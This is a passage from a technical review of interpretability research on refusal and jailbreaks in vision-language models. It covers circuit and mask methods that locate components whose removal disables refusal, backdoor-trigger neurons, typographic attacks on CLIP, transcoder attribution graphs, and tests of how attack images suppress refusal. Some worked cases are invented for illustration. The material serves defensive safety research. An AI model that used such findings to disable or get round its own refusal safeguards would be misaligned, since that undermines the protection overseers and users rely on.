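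Yu and colleagues give each unit a switch that determines whether it belongs to the circuit. The switches must be able to change gradually during training but give a yes or no for each unit, so they round each switch to 0 or 1 when the model runs and ignore the rounding when they compute gradients. A unit can be a single weight, a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. For refusal, they applied the switches to heads and neurons, so they found a set of components chosen together but did not test the connections between them.

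They adapted the objective to learn two masks at once. One leaves a large model that no longer refuses, and the other leaves a small circuit that refuses by itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. On a benchmark not used in training, it rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The MMLU score fell by 5.5 points to 64.2%, so the removed units also contributed to other abilities. In Qwen3-8B, removal raised the same two success rates to 99.2% and 94.2%.

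The small circuit in Llama-3.1-8B kept 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, and no harmful request succeeded against it. That alone doesn't show that the refusal circuit works, because a fragment that declines everything or writes nonsense would also have an attack success rate of zero. Yu and colleagues saw the second problem in a related experiment, where leaving out the rounding step gave zero attack success but also a score of zero on grade-school mathematics. The two masks also differ in size, so the units whose removal ends refusal are not the same set as the units that can refuse on their own.

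The related experiment tested backdoors, which are behaviours that the researchers had trained the model to produce in response to a trigger phrase. Removing 0.42% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0% on familiar data and 0.4% on new data. A backdoor is a useful test because the researchers know what caused it, but it may be more compact than refusal, which comes from much broader training.

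Mehrbod and colleagues trained masks on the edges in Llama-2-7B. They removed 5% of the edges while the model chose the first token of its answer to a jailbreak, then restored them for the rest of the answer. With the best masks, the model refused 80% of one set of jailbreaks. Replacing the first token with a random one led it to refuse 30%, so the circuit accounts for at most 50 percentage points. When the model wrote the whole answer without these edges, it produced nonsense.

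Masks need far fewer passes than ACDC, but the optimiser selects for any small subnetwork that gives the right outputs, which may not be the one the full model uses.

### What changes with images

Text experiments usually compare prompts that differ in one word. Replacing "Mary" with "Anna" leaves every other token in place, so each activation in one run has an obvious counterpart in the other. Pictures are harder to match because their content spreads over many tokens (256 per picture in Gemma-3-4B), and the same object can fall on different tokens in different pictures. If a map treats a head at each position as a separate component, a picture adds 256 components for every head.

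The tokens of a typed request and its picture version can't be matched position by position, because the two have different numbers of tokens. If the model uses the same number of tokens for two pictures, their positions can be matched, but position 40 may show a knife in one and a tablecloth in the other.

The choice of corrupted picture also determines what the circuit covers. A blank image removes all the content. Editing out one object keeps the background, so the circuit will include only what depends on that object. For an attack that uses written words, the natural choice is the same picture without the words. In the invented case of 200 requests, with a blank image as the corrupted picture, the circuit has to account for the 48-point gap.

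### Circuits for matched pictures and texts

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) asked whether VLMs use the same circuit for a picture as for a text with the same information. They built five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. In one, the model counted objects, such as bananas, in a photograph or in a list of words. The others covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

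Their circuits consist of attention heads and MLP neurons at particular positions, without the edges between them. To avoid having to find a matching picture for each prompt, they paired it with a random prompt from the same task that had a different answer. They scored every component with integrated gradients over five steps, then took the smallest set of top components that reached 80% faithfulness. Text circuits needed 7% of the components on average and picture circuits 15%.

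Nikankin and colleagues then divided each circuit by position into the data (the picture or the list), the question and the last token, where the answer begins. They measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit, and corrected it for chance:

corrected overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

If two circuits overlap by 20% and random circuits of the same sizes overlap by 5%, the overlap corrected for chance is about 16%. The circuits studied shared almost nothing at the data positions, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token, for an average of around 18% over the three parts.

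Two circuits can share few components and still do the same work, so the researchers also swapped parts between the picture and text circuits. Swapping the question parts or the last-token parts hardly lowered faithfulness in either direction. Swapping the data parts lowered it to the level of random components. Different components can therefore do interchangeable work after the picture has been processed, but that earlier processing is specific to pictures.

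The activations at image tokens gradually came to resemble those of the matching text, but mostly in later layers, after the question tokens had read from them. To test whether this delay lowers accuracy, Nikankin and colleagues recorded the image tokens' activations in a later layer and put them back into an earlier one, which is called back-patching. Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap to text. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

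Extra computation could also have produced these gains. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues did the same with text tokens, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. They chose the best layers for each model and task, which favours the method somewhat. Repeating the step several times usually made the models worse.

None of the tasks involved safety, but the results imply that a refusal circuit found with typed requests will probably lack the components that process the picture. They also fit Li and colleagues' finding that text neurons contribute to the refusal of harmful pictures, since the parts near the answer can be shared or interchangeable across text and pictures. Back-patching, which moves activations from later layers into earlier ones, could test whether a refusal failed because the model recognised the danger too late. This would probably be the reason if back-patching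 a harmful picture's activations restored the refusal and doing the same with a harmless picture did not cause one.

### Edges in vision transformers

Vision transformers, the type of network most VLMs use as encoders, have circuits with tested edges. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted ACDC to two of them, a classifier called ViT-B and a version of CLIP. For each class of object, they took 128 pictures that the model classified correctly and made corrupted copies by cutting out the object and filling in the gap. To limit the number of edges, they gave all the heads in a layer a single shared input, which reduces the count by a factor of roughly the number of heads per layer.

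The ViT-B circuits kept nearly full accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many for comparable accuracy, and plain EAP did little better than removing edges at random. The gradient shortcuts that make circuit discovery practical in large models may therefore perform worse on vision networks.

Żukowska and colleagues also looked for the circuit behind typographic attacks on CLIP. They used the picture with misleading words as the clean input and the same picture without the words as the corrupted input, so the search kept the edges that carry the attack. They then computed the average change the words cause at each sending component in the circuit and subtracted it from the component's output.

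| Misleading words | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small texts | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Text around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The subtraction strength was chosen so that attack success fell by about 90%, which makes the accuracy figures more informative. With large text, the intervention recovered about 15 of the 22 points lost to the attack. Steering the same number of edges outside the circuit did not have this effect.

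Żukowska and colleagues weakened the attack by intervening in early layers, whereas Hufe and colleagues found the responsible heads in the later layers of their smallest CLIP model. Both results can be right, because Hufe and colleagues changed only what heads write to the summary token, while Żukowska and colleagues also changed the image patches. The model may process the words in those patches several layers before a head copies the result to the summary token. A list of late heads would leave out this earlier step.

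Żukowska and colleagues use an example to show that switching off a circuit associated with violence can change how CLIP interprets a picture. They also measured the effect with a benchmark that inserts words for dangerous things into captions and checks whether CLIP wrongly matches pictures to the altered captions. Suppressing the circuits for assault rifles, revolvers or rifles lowered the rate of these errors from 11.7% to about 5%, without making ordinary matching worse.

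This does not yet explain a refusal, because CLIP does not refuse requests. The intervention also changes a sending component's output to every receiver, so its success is stronger evidence for the choice of components than for the individual edges. The evidence for the edges comes from the pruning and the accuracy that remains afterwards.

### Safety circuits in full vision-language models

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no edge-level circuit for refusal, or for any other safety behaviour, in a full VLM. Such work may exist, but the closest published results the search found fall short of a circuit like this in different ways.

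*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) finds that adding an image moves the model's overall internal representation away from the region typical of refusals and towards the region typical of successful jailbreaks. Removing the jailbreak-related part of this shift makes the model safer. A circuit should explain the shift, but the paper does not identify the components that carry it.

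*TraceRouter* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to tracing a route between components. It locates neurons in one layer that respond to harmful content, sets them to zero and records how much each neuron in the later layers changes. It then suppresses the later neurons that are active and change most. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised the rate of safe answers from 49.0% to 99.6% and lowered the score on a general test of visual skills by only 0.3 points. Suppressing the first group of neurons alone worked less well.

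Their results are good evidence that the defence works, but weaker evidence for their conclusion that harmful content travels along specific paths. They measure a neuron's total change, regardless of how the influence reached it, and they suppress neurons rather than connections. The full method also suppresses more neurons than the comparison does, which could explain part of its advantage. They ran the comparison with random paths on an image generator, not a VLM. The best setting in that generator multiplied the chosen activations by −1, which reverses the signal, although their description of severing a path suggests removing it.

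The methods for a proper attempt exist. In the invented case, a researcher could take the 96 or more requests that flip from refusal to compliance and use a blank image for the corrupted run. Scoring all edges with EAP-IG in five steps would take about 12 passes per request, or roughly 1,200 in total. Patching the 1,000 highest-scoring edges individually would take another 96,000 passes, which is feasible for a small model. Handling the image would be harder. The researcher would have to group hundreds of image positions without averaging away the few that matter, then check on new attack images that the same edges still carry the effect.

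## Tracing features from image to answer, and the limits of the method

Even a correct circuit made of numbered heads and neurons can be hard to interpret, because someone has to work out what each part responds to. Feature tracing instead uses the learned features of transcoders, which are easier to name, and computes how much each one contributes to one particular answer. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues published what they describe as the first circuit tracing in a VLM, using pictures of planets, animals and hands.

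### Why one neuron has several meanings

Each MLP layer in Gemma-3-4B has 10,240 neurons, far fewer than the words, objects and styles the model can distinguish. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. This works as long as only a few concepts occur at once.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts. A dog produces the activations (1, 0), a planet (0, 1) and a hammer (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both dogs and hammers, so neither "dog" nor "hammer" describes it accurately, but the two activations together still distinguish the three concepts. An auxiliary network with one unit for each activation pattern would give each concept its own unit.

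Real neurons mix meanings less than this suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's meaning is about as clear as a learned feature's if one looks only at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. The mixing appears at weaker activations. For example, when Gemma-3-4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings respond in layer 22, and learned features that each combine two to four neurons represent "red" more clearly.

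### Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder

At each token position, a transcoder multiplies the MLP's input x by a matrix, sets negative results to zero and keeps only the k largest:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

Each number in z is the activation of one feature. Every active feature then adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by its activation, to a constant:

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

During training, the language model's weights stay fixed while the transcoder's weights change to bring TC(x) closer to the MLP's real output. Yang and colleagues' transcoders have about 164,000 features per layer, with k set to 48, so their output at any position is a constant plus at most 48 vectors. Each vector should ideally stand for one recognisable thing.

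The transcoder's approximation error is

e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x)

and the graph includes this as an error node. If the MLP writes 5 along some direction and the transcoder writes 4.6, the error node supplies the missing 0.4. An error node can contribute to later features, but it has no meaning that anyone can name, and the graph doesn't trace its causes. The more an answer depends on error nodes, the less the named features explain.

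A small error does not guarantee that the features correspond to anything stable in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma-3-4B that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had about 256,000 features, only about 20,400 had a close match in the other transcoder, and most of these closely matched a single neuron. In ready-made transcoders for the Gemma 3 family, features that match a single neuron made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations in the later layers, depending on the size of the model.

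These tests used text inputs and models without instruction training, so image features could behave differently. Even so, a refusal map that depends on one transcoder's features may change if the transcoder is retrained. Training a second transcoder from a different random start would show which parts of the map stay the same.

### Computing an attribution graph

An attribution graph covers one input and one position in the answer. The researcher runs the model once and freezes three things at the values they had on that run: the attention patterns (how much each position draws from every other), the scaling factors in the normalisation steps, and the choice of which features are active. With these fixed, every remaining step is a multiplication or an addition. The contribution of a source feature s to a later feature t is then

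A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t), with w(s→t) = d_sᵀ J e_t

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the vector s writes to the residual stream, and e_t is the vector t uses to read from it. J describes how the frozen layers between s and t transform the signal, including moving it from one position to another.

Suppose a feature for reddish spheres has an activation of 4 on an image token and a weight of 0.5 to a later "Mars" feature, so it contributes 2. If the word "planet" contributes 1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input to the "Mars" feature is 3.5, leaving out constants. These contributions add up exactly in the frozen model, whereas the gradient scores used to rank edges estimate the effect of patching. The sum is exact only for the recorded run. Doubling the reddish-sphere feature's activation would raise the total to 5.5 in the frozen model, but in the real model it might also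 change the attention patterns and give a different total.

### Tracing circuits in Gemma-3-4B

Yang and colleagues trained their transcoders on 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 captioned photographs and 72,000 examples of questions about images. To build a graph, they start from up to ten of the most probable next tokens and work backwards to the features that influence them. They allow up to 7,500 features, then prune the graph to the nodes that carry 80% of the influence and the edges that carry 98%, which usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features. The graph's inputs are the prompt tokens and the 256 vectors that the connector passes on for the picture.

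The features in such a graph are unlabelled. To find out what each one responds to, the researchers collect the examples that activate it most strongly from a set of 28,000 images and 10,000 text passages. Adding a few dozen pictures of the graph's subject to this set helps, as 30 pictures of sea otters did for a graph about a sea otter. For a feature on an image token, the researchers also compute a heat map of the image regions the token draws on. They then group features with similar roles into nodes by hand and add up the attributions between the nodes.

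The clearest intervention used the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. Yang and colleagues traced one circuit for this picture and another for a picture of Earth. In the Mars run, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on the Earth features from the second circuit. The later features and the final answer changed to ones related to Earth.

This shows that the Earth features can produce the answer "Earth". It is weaker evidence about the Mars features, because the intervention changed both sets at once and activating the Earth features might have been enough without suppressing the Mars features. Yang and colleagues inspected the results qualitatively and did not measure a success rate. A quantitative version would patch many pairs of pictures, suppress and activate features in separate runs, and repeat this with the same number of random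 features.

### The missing sixth finger

In the second case, the model was shown a hand with six fingers and asked to complete "The number of fingers in the image is", and it wrongly answered five. The graph contains a direct path from the image vectors, through features for a hand and the number five, to the output. The score for "6" was no higher than the scores for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1, and Yang and colleagues found no feature for six or for six objects in the graph. The model therefore seems to have associated hands with five instead of counting.

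It is less clear what went wrong before that. Yang and colleagues say in one account that features for the digit 6 were suppressed, but in their more detailed analysis they find no such features. They think a fault in the encoder is more likely, because other pictures did activate features for groups of three objects, which suggests that the language model can receive and use a count. But they also allow that the model may have failed to use evidence of the sixth finger. The graph can't show which explanation is right because it starts after the encoder and connector. A probe for the number of fingers, trained on the image vectors, would show whether the information had reached the language model.

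The same ambiguity would arise with a refusal. If the graph for a harmful picture contained no feature for danger, the encoder could have failed to detect the danger, the transcoder could have failed to learn the feature, or pruning could have removed it.

### Where pictures and meanings meet

Yang and colleagues report that features combining an object's appearance with its meaning appear only from about layer 20 of the model's 34. Earlier features mostly respond to either pictures or text. For Mars, the graph runs from a general visual feature for planets through more specific ones to a single feature that responds to both the picture of Mars and the word. The picture also activated visual features for space shuttles, although it contained no shuttle, and the picture of the sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar.

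The layer-20 boundary has exceptions. In an addition problem shown as a picture, features for numerals appeared in the lower layers, so simple symbols may connect to their meaning earlier than objects do. The boundary also comes from people inspecting a few graphs of one model. However, the late timing fits what Nikankin and colleagues found for image tokens in three VLMs. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that image tokens in Gemma align with text features in later layers, but that those in a system built on Llama-3.1-8B did not without special training.

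This timing could matter for refusal. If danger in a picture isn't represented in the same form as danger in text until around layer 20, any refusal components in earlier layers that rely on the text form would miss it. The planet and otter examples make this a reasonable hypothesis to test, but they aren't evidence that the shared form appears at similar layers for harmful content.

### Testing visual grounding and hallucination

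Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to the same model in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* and added some measurements. Their transcoders had 40,960 features per layer and left about 5% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained.

They used the transcoder features to rank image patches by how much each contributed to a word in the photograph's caption, then set the top-ranked patches to zero and measured how far the word's probability fell. They compared this with sparse autoencoders, which describe what a layer's output contains without modelling how the layer computes it. In the examples shown, removing the patches chosen with transcoders lowered the probability further. It is hard to know from examples how large or reliable this advantage is across a whole dataset.

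Damianos and colleagues also paired photographs with questions that don't need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the top-ranked patches had almost no effect. That is weak support for the ranking, because removing any patches should have little effect if the model isn't using the picture. The graphs are more informative. They contained very few connections between the image tokens and the answer, so the method did not produce a false visual explanation.

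Damianos and colleagues ran a quantitative test on hallucinations, answers that claim things the image doesn't support. They took 100 answers that GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated and 50 it had labelled as correct, and described each answer's graph with five numbers, such as how many layers its paths span and how far apart the connected tokens are. A simple classifier using these numbers reached an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for random guessing in the same setup. The underlying differences were small. For example, connected tokens were on average 64.5 positions apart in hallucinated answers and 69.6 in correct ones, and this difference could partly reflect the length of the prompts and answers.

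An AUROC of 0.68 suggests that the shape of a graph carries some information, but it is far too low for checking individual answers. Damianos and colleagues warn that certifying a model as safe based on sparse circuit analysis alone could do harm.

### Joint features and other kinds of tracing

Another approach learns one set of features for pictures and text together. In *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment*, Shu and Li trained joint sparse autoencoders on LLaVA and found groups of visual and linguistic units that respond together to concepts such as food and animals. In their interventions, early-layer circuits were necessary for linking pictures to meanings, while later ones were increasingly sufficient to steer what the model wrote. This is consistent with early layers supplying information that later layers turn into words, but the fact that a unit can steer an answer doesn't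 show that the model normally uses it that way.

The most careful comparison of interventions used a model that generates images. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced features through a network that processes text and image tokens together, then used the resulting graphs to choose which features to change. People labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced them. With the same number of changed features, the graph-based choice corrected an object's habitual colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than choosing features that were active at the same time. The connections in the graph therefore helped in choosing features. The same experimental design would work for a VLM's answers.

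*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) traces a VLM's answers back to image and text tokens, including tokens that influence the answer indirectly through other tokens. Its method outperforms earlier ones on six visual reasoning benchmarks. It can show which part of a picture an answer depended on, but it doesn't identify internal features.

The circuits traced in VLMs concern objects, numbers and captions. The October 2026 literature search found no attribution graph of a refusal in a VLM. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compares graphs for 30 attack prompts with graphs for harmless ones in a text model, Llama-2-7B-chat. Only four of the attacks succeeded, and ablating the top three features in each case stopped none of the four. The paired prompts also differed in subject, so some of the differences between their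 graphs may be unrelated to the attack.

### Why image features are hard to name and separate

The meaning of a text feature is often clear from the word that activates it and a few neighbouring words. Image features are harder to interpret because an image token has no word attached, and the encoder has already mixed information from across the picture into its vector. This mixing means that the heat maps that are supposed to show the vector's source sometimes highlight irrelevant regions. Even a good heat map leaves several possible interpretations. A feature that responds to a kitchen knife on a table could stand for the knife, its shape, metal, or kitchens in general.

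Features are hardest to name in the early layers. Many of the features that Yang and colleagues trained in those layers never became active, and they have no mature method for identifying low-level patterns such as textures and colours. An attack image that works through fine visual detail might therefore activate few recognisable features.

*Interpretability Transfer* trains the connector to express image tokens in terms of features that researchers have already named for text. This gives image tokens readable labels, but it changes the connector, so the resulting map describes the retrained model. A company would have to check that its original model fails in the same way and for the same reason.

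Image features also often have near-duplicates. Each layer has a separate transcoder, so when a feature persists through several layers, each transcoder may learn its own copy. Yang and colleagues frequently saw such copies active together and suspect that the density of information in image vectors makes the duplication worse. Ablating one copy may change little because the others remain. To test "the knife feature", an experimenter has to find the copies and change them together.

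Damianos and colleagues found that only 4 of their 40,960 features responded to exactly one token. Half responded to between 21 and 100 different tokens. This test is strict, since a good feature for dogs should respond to "dog", "puppy" and "dogs", but it shows that one short name will rarely cover everything a feature responds to.

If visual safety is spread over many weak contributions, as Li and colleagues' search suggests, pruning the graph to its strongest influences could also discard most of what produces a refusal.

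### What the graph leaves out

Freezing attention leaves out an important part of the explanation. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that an attack string drew attention away from the harmful instruction. An attribution graph of such a run would show the features for harm contributing less to refusal than usual, because J would carry less of their signal to the final position, but it would not show what drew the attention away. If an attack image works the same way, the graph would miss the cause there too. Comparing attention patterns between the blank-image and attack-image runs would at least show the shift, and patching the patterns of individual heads could test whether it affects refusal.

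The interventions have a different weakness. Yang and colleagues ran them on the replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for all 34 MLP layers. Each layer then receives the errors of the layers before it. A feature can therefore control the answer in the replacement model and have a weaker effect, or none, in the original. The remedy is to add the change to the original model's residual stream:

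h ← h + (new activation − old activation) × d

where d is the vector that the feature writes.

The graph also omits the encoder, where some failures begin. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tried to include the encoder for CLIP. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers as well as their own. On a set of 100 object classes, CLIP's accuracy was 80.4%. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, accuracy was 80.9% when the replacement applied only to the summary token, but 68.9% when it applied to every token. Replacing the MLPs in only the last five of the 12 layers left accuracy at 80.4%.

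The loss therefore builds up when the replacement includes the early processing of image patches, which many VLMs pass to the language model. Chatzoudis and colleagues did not model attention or attach a language model, so an unbroken trace from pixels to a refusal would still need both steps.

### What it costs, and what newer tools save

Yang and colleagues trained their transcoders on 8 H100 GPUs for about 60 hours. The later steps take less computation per image, but they must be repeated for each new graph.

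| Step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training the transcoders, once per model | 480 |
| Computing one graph | 0.33 |
| Collecting activations to label its roughly 1,000 features | 20 |
| Computing and labelling 100 graphs without reusing labels | about 2,030 |

Labelling is nearly all of the work of making a graph, and the 20 hours cover only the computation. People still have to look at the examples, name the features and draw the circuit. This manual work is also why Yang and colleagues had difficulty evaluating their circuits quantitatively.

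In the invented case, 96 requests changed from refusal to compliance. Tracing each with a blank image and with an attack image would take 192 graphs, or about 3,900 GPU-hours if no feature labels were reused. The typed request is the same in both runs, so many features would recur, and storing each label the first time would save much of that time. The experimenter could also compare the graphs first and label only the features whose contributions change.

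Newer libraries ease several of these problems for text models. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) built *CLT-Forge*, a library for training cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can replace a chain of near-duplicates. They trained one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on 8 H100s (136 GPU-hours), and compression reduced the stored training data from about 20 terabytes to 4. The library also collects the examples that activate each feature most strongly and has a language model describe the feature. However, it still treats attention patterns as fixed.

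Cross-layer features may be a new source of error. In preliminary tests on two small text models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features relying most on cross-layer connections were the least like any neuron in the model. They suspect that these connections do not match the original computation. A shorter graph may therefore be easier to read but less accurate.

Ready-made transcoders can save the initial 480 hours. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, including the 4B, with cross-layer versions for the two smallest. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests using about 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000 when the compute needed to trace circuits is a concern.

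However, McDougall and colleagues trained all of these on text. Yang and colleagues found that transcoders trained on a mixture of text and images explained more of the variation than ones trained on text alone, especially in the middle layers, although each kind was tested on the type of data it was trained on. A researcher should measure a text-trained transcoder's error on image tokens before using it to trace an attack image.

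## Showing that the attack works through the mapped components

Ablation finds components that refusal depends on. An attack may leave all of them unchanged and prevent refusal through other parts of the model, and most maps don't rule this out.

An attack can work without changing a component that refusal depends on. As an invented example, suppose a VLM's refusal margin is A + B − 1, where A is a neuron that responds to harm in the typed request and B is an attention head that reads the picture. With a blank image, A is 4 and B is 0, so the margin is 3 and the model refuses. With an attack image, A is still 4 but B is −4, so the margin is −1 and the model complies. Setting A to zero in the blank-image run also gives a margin of −1, so A is necessary for refusal. But the attack works entirely through B, which a search on typed requests would have missed because B contributes nothing to an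 ordinary refusal.

The 105 text neurons that Li and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL-7B could be like A. The model relies on them to refuse typed requests, but an attack image may leave them unchanged.

### Restoring the unattacked values

A direct test runs the same request twice. The experimenter first sends the request with a blank image and records the values of the mapped components. The experimenter then sends it with the attack image, but replaces each mapped component's value with the recorded one. The rest of the model still responds to the attack image. A judge then reads the full answer and decides whether the model refused.

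Over a set of requests, this gives the mediated share:

mediated share = (restored − attacked) / (unattacked − attacked)

All three terms are refusal rates. In the invented case of 200 requests, the model refuses 88% with a blank image and 40% with an attack image. If restoring the mapped components raises refusal to 66%, the share is 26/48, or 54%. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen components of the same kind raises refusal only to 44%, a share of 4/48, or 8%. So about half of the attack's effect depends on what it does to the mapped components. The other 22 points must come from changes elsewhere.

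The recorded values should come from the blank-image run. A run with only the typed request has no values at the image positions, and using it would mix the effect of having any image with the effect of the attack.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to keep overwriting values once the model starts answering. In the prompt, the two runs can be matched position by position if both images use the same number of tokens. Once the answers diverge, a value recorded in the middle of "I cannot help with that" has no counterpart in an answer that began with "Sure". Overwriting each new word's values with the refusal's would come close to dictating the answer. Restoring values only in the prompt avoids this.

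A high share means little if the experimenter restores nearly everything, for example by swapping the connector's whole output. A share of 54% from restoring 50 neurons is much more informative than 95% from restoring an entire layer, so the size of the restored set belongs next to the share.

Shares of separate components don't necessarily add up to the share of the whole set. Suppose an attack lowers the contributions of two heads by 2 each, which takes the margin from 3 to −1. Restoring either head brings the margin back to 1, which is enough for a refusal. Each head then has a share of 100% if the experimenter counts refusals, but only 50% if they measure the margin. If the attack had lowered each head by 4 instead, the margin would be −5, and restoring one head would bring it only to −1. Each head alone would then have a share of zero in refusals, although restoring both would recover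 everything. The experimenter should therefore restore all the mapped components at once before assigning shares to individual ones.

### Putting attacked values into an unattacked run

The reverse test starts from the blank-image run and gives the mapped components the values they had under attack. In the invented case, if refusal falls from 88% to 70%, those values reproduce 18 points of the 48-point drop, or 38%.

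The two tests can disagree because restoring measures how far the attack's changes to these components are necessary, while the reverse test measures how far they are sufficient. If an attack has to suppress two groups of heads together, restoring one group will remove a large share of the attack's effect, but giving only that group attacked values will reproduce a small share. The pattern is reversed when an attack has two independent routes, because either route can produce the effect without the other.

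Two published patching results don't measure an attack, though they look like mediated shares. *From Detection to Refusal* patched between harmful and neutral prompts, and Foo and Lee reversed a loss of refusal margin that they had caused themselves.

The choice of components to restore depends on what one thinks an attack image does. Researchers have proposed three accounts.

### Harm that the model no longer recognises

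On one account, an image makes the model represent a harmful request as safe. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared image inputs with text versions in which a caption replaced the image. They trained probes on two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones. In the middle layers, the probes were right about 90% of the time on the text versions but only about 65% on the image versions. A probe trained on the text versions and tested on the image versions labelled about 70% of the unsafe inputs as safe.

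Zou and colleagues then measured which way the image moves the activations. They computed a direction s from unsafe to safe text inputs, and a second direction from text versions to image versions. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7 for harmful requests that got past refusal and below 0.2 for those the model declined. Blank images also moved activations somewhat towards the safe side.

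So far this is correlation. The intervention that Zou and colleagues propose, ShiftDC, comes close to a restore test on one direction. If x_image and x_text are the activations for the two versions of an input, they replace x_image with

x_image − [(x_image − x_text) · s / ‖s‖²] s

This sets the activation's position along s to match the text version and leaves the rest of the image's effect in place.

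When requests about illegal activity were shown to LLaVA-1.5-7B as pictures of text, attack success fell from 70.3% to 6.4%. The same requests as plain text succeeded 10.2% of the time. Zou and colleagues count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so subtracting each figure from 100% gives the refusal rate. The mediated share would be the 63.9-point fall divided by the original 60.1-point gap between pictures and plain text, or 106%.

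For requests about malware, the same calculation gives 476%. The correction lowered attack success from 72.1% to 12.6%, far below the 59.6% for plain text, so it must do more than undo the image's effect. One possible reason is that the restored values come from a version with a caption, which may spell out the danger more clearly than the plain request. The correction also lowered success for pictures made by an image generator, which had no attack effect to undo. Averaged over 13 kinds of request, these pictures succeeded slightly less often than plain text (45.4% against 49.2%), and the correction reduced their success to 38.0%.

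ShiftDC provides causal evidence that this direction affects refusal in VLMs. It doesn't measure how much of an attack works through the direction, because the captioned text is not the unattacked input.

Whether an image pushes activations towards or away from refusal may also depend on the model. D'Incà and colleagues found that merely adding an image moved activations towards refusal in the VLMs they studied, whereas Zou and colleagues found that it moved activations towards those of safe inputs. The difference could come from the models or from how each study computed the direction.

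### Harm that the model recognises but does not refuse

The second account places the failure later. The model registers the harm, but the signal doesn't lead to a refusal.

Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, looked for this failure in six audio models. They trained a probe on each layer to distinguish harmful clips that the models had answered unsafely from harmless clips that they had answered safely. The probes separated the two groups increasingly well in the middle and later layers. Liao and colleagues also converted each layer's activations into word probabilities and added up the probability of refusal openers, which stayed near zero even in late layers. They call this difference the risk-to-refusal gap.

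The low refusal probability is not very surprising, because Liao and colleagues had selected clips that the models answered and averaged the probability over the whole answer, where refusal openers are rare after the first few words. The probe result is more important but has a possible confound. The attacks included altered recordings and conversations between several speakers, while the harmless clips used to train the defence were synthetic speech. If the probe's data were similar, the probe could have separated the clips partly by how they sound. Liao and colleagues describe both measures as proxies.

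For images, *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao et al., 2025) measured how closely each layer's activations resemble a set of refusal words. The resemblance was strong for direct harmful requests but weaker for jailbreaks, where it also peaked in later layers. The peak came latest when the jailbreak included a generated picture. Attacks with later peaks succeeded more often. This is also a correlation, so the delay could be a symptom of whatever defeats refusal rather than the cause.

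Jiang and colleagues also used the signal to detect malicious inputs. With LLaVA, it reached an AUROC of 0.997 on one set of image attacks and 0.846 on another. These results are hard to reconcile with the 65% accuracy that Zou and colleagues' probes reached on a model of the same family. The choice of harmless inputs may partly explain the difference, because harmful and harmless pictures from different sources are easier to tell apart than pictures matched for content.

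The causal evidence for this account comes from text models. Yin and colleagues started with about 10,000 attack samples and kept only those where the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked version. This left 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. They measured how much each attention head contributes to the refusal direction at the end of the instruction, and compared plain requests with attacked ones.

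The attacks weakened 21 heads in Llama-3-8B, most of them in early layers, and strengthened 17 others, mainly in the middle layers. The words of the original request affected both groups about equally. The difference came from the text the attacks added, which typically lowered the first group's contribution by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the second group's by about as much.

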